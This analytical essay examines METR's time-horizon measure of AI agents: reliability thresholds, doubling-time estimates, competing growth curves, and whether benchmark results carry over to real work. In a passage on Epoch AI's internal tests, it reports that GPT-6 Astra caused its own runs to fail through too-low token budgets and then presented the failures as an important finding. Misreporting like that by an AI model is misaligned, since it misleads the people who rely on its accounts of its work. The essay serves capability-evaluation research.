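The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little under half the estimate, while the upper end is more than five times it. The suite has many tasks that take people a few hours, and results on these limit how low the horizon can be. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper end comes from extending a curve past the longest task.

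A few results on the longest tasks can therefore change the estimate substantially. Cotra counted 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The curve fitted to Opus 4.6's results has a slope of about 0.6 and predicts 56% success on eight-hour tasks. If the curve had the same slope but predicted 66%, a difference equivalent to about two tasks out of 19, the horizon would be about 24 hours instead of 12.

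Two months later, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. When an agent passes nearly every long task, testers learn little more than a lower bound on its horizon, just as they learn only a lower bound on the difficulty of a task that every agent fails. Reporting such a result as "at least 16 hours" would be more honest than giving a number with an enormous interval. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November 2026 update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has since added longer tasks, which raise the limit on the horizons it can measure.

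### Choosing a success rate

Kwa and colleagues made the 50% horizon their main measure because it is the easiest to estimate. Results are most informative near 50%, and different curves fitted to the same data tend to agree there. But few people would hand over a job without checking the result if the success rate were only 50%. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, and METR's alternative curves make it up to twice as long for recent models.

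It also matters whether 80% refers to tasks of typical difficulty or to tasks drawn at random. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of one-hour task, on which an agent succeeds 99%, 80% and 20% of the time. It succeeds on 80% of the middle kind but only 66% of tasks drawn at random, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures describe the middle kind, and so overstate 80% horizons roughly tenfold. The two measures do differ, but an error that large is doubtful. METR fits its curve to results from all its tasks, including the hard ones, and its alternative methods, some of which track the average success rate at each length, mostly gave longer 80% horizons than its main method.

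Another option is to use people as the standard instead of a fixed success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an agent's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's human testers, which is where the two success curves cross. This measure can't locate a threshold when the curves are nearly parallel, because a tiny change in either one moves the crossing point enormously. It gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to a comment in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the figure falls to 35.9 minutes assuming that better-paid testers would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

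A 99% success rate is the natural choice for work that has to succeed almost every time, but a 99% horizon is nearly impossible to measure with present suites. An agent would have to pass 299 independent tasks in a row, all of about the same difficulty, before a tester could be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99%. METR's whole suite has fewer tasks than that, and repeated runs of the same task would not count as new tasks.

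The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that if 2% of tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Right once and right every time

A test of very easy questions shows how much the required reliability can change a result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. Each attempt was a single answer without tools, so the exam measures language models rather than agents.

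The results can be scored in three ways. Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six attempts. Its chance of being right on a single try is 83%. If four of the six attempts are drawn at random, the chance that at least one is right is 100%, and the chance that all four are right is 33%.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Given four attempts at each of a family's four variants, they got at least one answer right in every family, but all 16 right in only 85.8% of families on average. Across all 18 models, the gap between the at-least-one and all-16 rates ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so models that score almost the same when one success is enough can differ widely when all 16 attempts must succeed.

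The best models were still more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the failures cluster in certain families. This clustering makes repeated runs a poor source of data, but it also lets users learn which kinds of question to keep away from a model. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

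Individual people scored 90.8% on the original question in each family, below the best models' single-try scores. Neither figure is a fair estimate of general reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved, which raises the human score, and that at least one model had failed, which lowers the models' scores.

Their checks also show how hard it is to write tasks with few enough faults to locate a 99% threshold. An audit removed 115 of the 251 question families that remained after the human test, for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. These questions take a person about a minute, and an agent task that takes a day has far more places where such a fault could occur.

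## What thresholds show about the pace of progress

The thresholds of successive agents show how fast agents are improving. METR expresses the pace as a doubling time, which is how long it takes for the longest measured time horizon to double. It plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against the model's release date, fits a straight line, and calculates

doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

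Horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3-fold a year, and those that double every three and a half months grow about tenfold.

### Published doubling times

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR recalculated the trend in January 2026, when it enlarged its task suite. The 95% intervals are in brackets where METR gives them.

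| Models released | 2025 suite, 170 tasks | January 2026 suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period are nearly equal partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning those models on the new suite.

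The doubling time falls from 196 days in the slowest estimate on the old suite to 89 days in the fastest estimate on the new one. About three-quarters of that drop, on a logarithmic scale, comes from looking at newer models, since starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time on the old suite to 109 days. The rest comes from the new suite, which lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, making the trend steeper.

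The new figure for models since 2023 falls within the old interval, but this is only weakly reassuring. METR points out that the interval shows how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 110 days, after another change of tasks. This is between January's figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't evidence that progress sped up further during 2026.

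### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A trend can be more reliable than the individual horizons it is based on. Suppose the true horizon rises from 10 minutes to 160 over 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, the measured horizon would rise from 20 minutes to 320, which is still four doublings. But if they took twice as long only on the longer tasks, the horizon would seem to rise from 10 minutes to 320, which is five doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

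ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time in METR's data changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even when a shared error shifted every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Correcting the mistaken penalty in METR's fitting program lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The error therefore affected the estimated growth rate as well as the horizons themselves. An error of that size at one end of the trend line equals about a third of a doubling. If horizons double every 131 days, it would make the doubling time look about 4% too short over three years of data and about 10% too short over one year. Such errors therefore distort trends fitted to the newest models most, because those trends cover less time.

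ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which nobody outside METR can test. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, recent horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. The times for most of the longest tasks are guesses, and they could have the opposite effect if they tend to be too long.

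Changing the definition of a horizon can matter more than any of this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the point where an agent's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. It reports a doubling time of 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Much of that speed arises because, when the curves are nearly parallel, small changes in either one move the crossing point a long way.

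The 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, about a year later, the 50% horizon rose about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fivefold. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, one reader notes that Opus 4.6 is close to the old straight line on the 80% plot. It's unclear how much of this difference is real. Fitting one slope to all agents predicts results better than fitting a separate slope to each, and if METR does that, both horizons have to grow at the same rate.

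### Four curves through the same points

Reporting a doubling time assumes that growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) tests that assumption by fitting an item response model to METR's results, with ability following one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic that bends upwards, a power law that can bend either way, or a saturating curve that levels off. In this model, a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

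Moss compared all four by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their scores differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon are far apart.

| Ability over time | Horizon of one month (95% interval) | Horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
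| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. That interval applies only if the straight line is right, and it is too narrow, as Moss says, because the analysis treats every human time as exact.

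A METR researcher replied in the comments that the data go back to 2019 and that the more sharply curved shapes would fit the early years badly. When Moss added the older models, the four scores moved even closer together, although the combined data have a visible bend that no single smooth curve follows well. The added data didn't settle the question, and it's doubtful that results for GPT-2 would help much in predicting growth after 2026.

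Moss's figures also show that a constant error has little effect on a forecast. The tenfold error that Moss alleges in METR's 80% horizons equals about 3.3 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, it would delay a forecast by about 14 months. The choice of curve has a larger effect, moving the 125-year date by two and a half years.

### Whether other measures confirm the acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress since 2023 on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. It fitted eight growth curves to only the early data, scored each curve's predictions for the next six months, then added the next AI model to the data and repeated this. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits all the data afterwards, because a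 flexible curve can fit past data and still predict badly.

On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, rather than a single line. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not give an exact rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

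Three measures in agreement sound like strong confirmation, but they are far from independent. One of them is METR's horizon itself. The capabilities index tracks that horizon closely, as Ho and colleagues showed when they used the index to predict the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Their conversion is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

They found that capability, on their original scale, had risen by 0.55 a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67). The formula converts this to a 7.6-fold yearly rise in the horizon, or a doubling about every four months. That is close to METR's figure, but Ho and colleagues had estimated the formula from METR's horizons.

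The measures also test the same language models, whose developers train them heavily on tasks like those in the benchmarks. A writer for Transformer, an AI news site, raises this objection to METR's comparison across domains and adds that many of the times given for humans to complete the tasks are guesses. If developers concentrate on code and mathematics, progress will speed up on all the measures made of code and mathematics tasks at the same time.

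In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) suggests that the measures may also share a flaw. The acceleration began in 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. If the statistical model doesn't fully allow for that difference, steady progress will appear to speed up once AI models reach the steeper benchmarks. METR's suite has a similar break between the tasks that take seconds and the longer ones, and the time horizon began to grow faster at about the point where leading models passed that break.

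WeirdML fits this explanation, since it is a single collection with a shallow slope. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation that recent training has not targeted WeirdML's setting, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change of pace could go unnoticed. Lewis calls the case for a shared flaw far from conclusive, because benchmarks could have become steeper while models really did start improving faster.

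The acceleration on programming and mathematics is probably real, because it is too large, and predicts held-out data too well, to be a quirk of one task suite. There is little evidence that it extends to other fields. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in fields where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that in one of the judgment tasks in METR's November update, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

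A more recent acceleration is harder to assess. METR estimated from scores on Anthropic's internal capability index that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably drove much of the gain, but it cites no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published points and found that they also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. A one-time jump would be weaker evidence of how fast the next models will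 improve.

### Exponential in which unit

Lewis has a more basic objection to all of these trends. To say that progress is accelerating, we need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not whether the gap between them is twice as large as the gap between two other models.

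A hypothetical agent illustrates the problem. Its horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, with a slope of 0.8.

| Month | Horizon | Doublings since the start | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 16% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 25% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 36% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 64% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 5 | 75% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 6 | 84% |

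The same agent's progress is exponential when measured in hours and steady when measured in doublings, while its success rate rises faster for a year and then more slowly. The difference between the Epoch index's gentle line and the steep curve of METR's horizon is also one of scale, since the index rises roughly in step with the horizon's logarithm.

Treating time horizon as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. By the figures Lewis uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. When a quantity more than doubles, the increase is larger than its entire previous value. On this reading, the 426-minute increase between the two versions was therefore a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

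Lewis also suggests why horizons might grow exponentially while ability grows steadily. The time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Completion times for the same task vary as this predicts, with a more able person faster by a constant multiple. If so, the exponential in METR's plot may come from how human working time increases with difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch complicates this further, because within it even equal multiples of time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty.

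The best reply is that forecasts of concrete events don't need a natural unit. "When will an agent complete half of the 40-hour tasks in this suite?" has the same answer whether the chart shows hours, doublings or index points. A commenter on Lewis's post observes that engineers work this way. They list the outcomes they care about and the things they can measure, then build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements and keep checking it. Lewis largely accepts this and recommends breaking questions about capability into specific ones.

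Units still affect a forecast because they influence which curve a forecaster draws. In the table above, someone at month 12 who extended a straight line through the last two horizons would predict 12 hours for month 16, while someone who extended a straight line through the doublings would predict 16 hours. New results can settle this disagreement, and Epoch AI's test on later data is one way to do so. There is no such test for whether an agent with a 16-hour horizon is "really" twice as capable as one with an eight-hour horizon. Claims about acceleration are safest when they specify the quantity, such as the logarithm of the horizon on METR's suite.

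### Sudden jumps

Researchers in the early 2020s described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and large ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an arithmetic answer has ten digits and the scorer accepts it only if all ten are right. With independent errors, these would be the scores:

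| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit rises gradually, while the all-or-nothing score goes from almost zero to almost perfect. The same compounding makes the Tower of Hanoi collapse look sharp. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, the improvement with size became much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Small tests also make progress look more sudden than it is, since a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on 100 questions.

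Later work found that scoring doesn't fully explain sudden gains in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, even under scores that give partial credit. Some abilities may therefore have a real threshold, but identifying one requires a measure that can detect gradual progress and shows none before that point.

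Most agent benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring, so scores should rise quickly from near zero even under steady progress. The speed of the rise also depends on the benchmark's slope. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, leading models would need roughly a year to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but more than two years on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

An agent can cross its 50% threshold on a set of tasks through gradual improvement. Evidence of a discontinuity would be performance well above the previous trend on a measure that gives partial credit, or on many tasks of different difficulty. The shift Epoch AI found with reasoning models is evidence of this kind because it appears in the level of several indexes, not just in one benchmark's pass rate.

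For the user, though, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one. A program that is 90% correct may be useless until the last few percent are fixed. In that case the jump in usefulness is real, and the smooth measure is valuable because it shows that the jump is approaching.

### How past extrapolations turned out

Progress sped up in 2025, but by much less than the boldest forecasts implied. In August of that year, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

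*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, has a similar record for 2025. Commenters in tdo's thread noted that one of its curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. METR's 80% horizon for the leading model at that point, Claude Opus 4.5, was about 42 minutes, according to a METR researcher's comment on Moss's post. The commenters also noted that *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on a software benchmark by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

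Forecasters then made the opposite error and predicted too little progress. On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

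The horizon of roughly one work week that Faisal reported for recent models, about 40 hours, is well above the January median and well below the March guess. It can also serve as a rough check on METR's own trends. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025. Twelve months of growth at each of the rates METR published in January gives the following:

| Doubling time | Period it was fitted to | Projected horizon, late November 2026 |
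|---|---|---|
| 197 days | since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 37 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 93 hours |

The middle rate comes closest, which is a good result for a simple extrapolation, but the uncertainty in a single horizon at this length is wide enough to cover all three projections. The year is also a weak test of *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

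*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would reflect the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones and would not change the doubling time. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, progress on OpenAI's internal work will be slower than benchmarks suggest.

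Extrapolations beyond a few weeks of human time are also uncertain because longer projects can often be divided into shorter tasks. Cotra notes that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project can usually be divided, and a year-long one nearly always can. If longer projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of almost any size, and its horizon would rise sharply with little further gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task. METR has measured too few tasks of that length to settle the question.

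## Whether benchmark thresholds carry over to real work

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon completes about half of the eight-hour tasks in METR's suite. METR warns against concluding that it could also complete half of the eight-hour jobs in an office. METR's testers lack an employee's context, and its tasks are mostly about software. METR also points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best agent had a horizon of about an hour, yet Kwa and colleagues wrote that agents could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

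### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small experiment that scored the same agent's code in two ways. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the average was 1.3 hours. For the first score, a program ran the maintainers' tests for their own solutions. The agent never saw these tests. For the second, METR's researchers read one attempt per issue and judged whether the project could merge it (add it to the program) without substantial further work. They discarded attempts in which the agent had found the maintainers' solution online, which left 15 to review.

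The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. With a one-hour horizon and a slope like GPT-5's, it should pass about 44% of tasks that take 1.3 hours. Its threshold therefore carried over well when a program did the scoring. But the reviewers found that none of the 15 attempts could be merged, including the four that passed the tests.

| Fault | Share of the 11 attempts that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
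|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these faults. Apart from the main function, code that passed the tests was about as faulty as code that failed them.

Four passing attempts are too few to estimate how often a maintainer would accept such code. If the true acceptance rate were 50%, maintainers would still reject all four about 6% of the time. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports later evidence that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often the same maintainers would reject human-written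 changes. METR's two projects have unusually high standards and its scaffold was basic, so a better-equipped agent would probably have done better on a less demanding project.

A constant rejection rate has an odd effect on the time horizon. Suppose an agent has an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, and maintainers reject half of its passing work at every task length.

| Human time of task | Passes the tests | Accepted by maintainers |
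|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 42% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 12% |

The acceptance rate never reaches 50%, even on the shortest tasks, so by this standard the agent has no 50% horizon. It may still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each passing attempt mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the issues had originally taken. Over all 15 attempts, the average was 42 minutes, so starting from the agent's code would save roughly 36 minutes per issue, minus the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work.

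Those costs can exceed the saving. In METR's own randomized trial, which supplied the issues, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human time alone probably can't explain how hard a task is, and proposes also recording the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to complete it. Under that measure, a nearly finished repair would get most of the credit.

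### Tasks that call for judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes work that no test suite can score. Models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. The arguments probably come from the dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

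METR's ratings of models on evaluation design have risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be competent without being one the staff would want to use. The ratings also depend on the opinions of one organization's staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

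The contrast also appears within a single model. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a separate, open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Low general ability can't explain that weakness. But without a common difficulty scale for the two kinds of task, we can't equate the difficulty of designing an evaluation with that of a software task that takes a given number of hours.

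### Other occupations

Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that the time a task takes humans is a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of jobs, so the time horizon may not be a sensible unit there. Nguyen and Fithian list that study among the challenges to the time horizon's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it is said to measure.

A weak relationship between time and success makes the success curve flat. On METR's suite, the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold with each doubling of human time, a slope of about 0.85. The table compares a slope of 0.8 with one of 0.2, at which the odds rise only 1.15-fold per doubling. The figures are illustrative and don't come from Mertens and colleagues.

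| | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon if the agent completes 55% of one-hour jobs | 1.3 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Horizon if it completes 60% of one-hour jobs | 1.7 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Success on eight-hour jobs, given 55% on one-hour jobs | 19% | 45% |

With the flat curve, a gain of five percentage points nearly triples the horizon, so small errors in the data would greatly distort the horizon estimate. The agent also does almost as well on eight-hour jobs as on one-hour jobs. This is encouraging for long jobs, but it means an employer can't make the agent reliable by giving it shorter work.

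Agents did worse on freelance jobs, though these results are older and describe agents from 2025. A reader's comment on an Epoch AI article cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. In about 46% of the failures, the work was complete but below a professional standard, and in another 36% it was incomplete or malformed. These results don't directly contradict GPT-5's horizon of about two hours, since many of the projects may have taken people much longer than that.

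### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own employees' work, including designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research projects. The graders used the standards Epoch AI applies to human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task has a rubric, or list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to an agent. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

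A score of 65% means the agent met 65% of the requirements, not that it completed 65% of the tasks. If a task had ten requirements and the agent met each one independently, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time with a 65% chance of meeting each, 14% of the time with an 82% chance, and 60% of the time with a 95% chance.

The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and included too much information, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

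Epoch AI's November article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six newer models met its employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the gap between them typically varied by 25 points from task to task, its standard error over 11 tasks would be about 7.5 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 17-point difference. An index built from benchmarks can therefore miss a difference that matters a lot to an employer.

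The finding that no model met the standard on any task makes agents look less capable than they are. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once agents can do it, agents will always fail the tasks that remain. Two Claude models also performed at the level of a contractor, though not of an employee, when analyzing a data center. As with METR's timings, the result depends on which people the agents have to match.

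The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is more worrying for anyone who hopes to leave an agent unsupervised, because an agent that can't recognize better work won't produce it by checking and revising its own.

### Jobs that researchers delegate

Results from inside the AI companies come closest to answering the question about eight-hour jobs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for research work that its employees gave to agents. The agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

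On a curve with a slope of 0.6 to 0.8, 46% success on such tasks implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can reportedly manage about 40 hours on benchmark tasks, roughly 18 times as long. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam reports ratios of 33 and 41. The same comparisons imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

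Putting OpenAI's two horizons on one curve gives a rough answer for an eight-hour job.

| | Benchmark tasks | OpenAI's delegated work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 40 hours | about 2.2 hours |
| Slope | 0.6 (assumed) | about 0.6 |
| Predicted success at 8 hours | 72% | 32% |

All of these numbers are uncertain. The 40-hour horizon is second-hand, Naam extrapolated the METR equivalents from Epoch AI's index, and the figures may not all describe the same model. But the conclusion that real work is much harder than benchmark work of the same length would hold even if the numbers were fairly far off. OpenAI also reports that its own models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original suite.

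Some of the gap may come from jobs that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. METR confirms that each of its tasks is possible, but an employee can delegate a job that turns out to be impossible. This matters most at high success rates. If 10% of delegated jobs were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, a true 80% horizon of 38 minutes would then appear to be 12 minutes.

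The figures also seem to conflict with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two are compatible if human direction accounts for most of the gap. An agent that fails half of its three-hour tasks when working alone might finish a three-day task if a researcher defines it well and corrects the agent along the way.

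### Why the same hours are harder at work

Missing context could explain a large part of the gap at OpenAI. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues from METR's own code. If "two to four hours" refers to OpenAI's own researchers, an outsider might need 10 to 72 hours for the same job, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon should fail many such jobs. If so, the benchmark measures the agent correctly, and the error comes from comparing a newcomer's hours with an expert's.

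Missing context explains less of the agent's failures in the merging experiment. METR's researchers read all 18 issues and judged that none required private knowledge, since the projects discuss everything in public and document their rules. The agent could have looked up how each project formats its code and what documentation it expects. It failed to meet requirements that the issues didn't state and the tests didn't check.

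A common explanation for that failure is how models are trained. Developers improve models by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check, and *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes the standard view that this favors work in which good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. The results from METR and Epoch AI fit this explanation well. OpenAI's fit less well, because its agents failed most of the complex inference coding, and developers have trained models most heavily on code.

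*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's records of agents at work for task properties that would explain why agents are much better at some tasks than at others, and found little or no support for any hypothesis. The author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and method. METR's suite is also poorly suited to the question because a program scores every task in it, which leaves no work that can't be checked automatically for comparison.

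### Human failures and improving agents

People don't meet strict standards every time either. METR's testers succeeded in only about half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and reviewers routinely send back employees' first drafts. A fair comparison would have reviewers grade human and agent work without knowing which was which. This objection is strongest against the merging experiment, which had no such comparison, and weaker against the philosophical arguments, where METR found that people did better than the models.

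There is a better case for expecting the gap to shrink. METR's reviewers saw the agent make decent though incomplete progress on documentation and quality, and METR suggests that such skills may be improving about as fast as the ability to pass tests, but from a lower starting point. If horizons on real work also double every 110 days, the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimated for METR's tasks, an 18-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 15 months. Developers could also use language models as judges to train agents on work that a program can't check, though a model that prefers its own output to better human work would be a poor judge.

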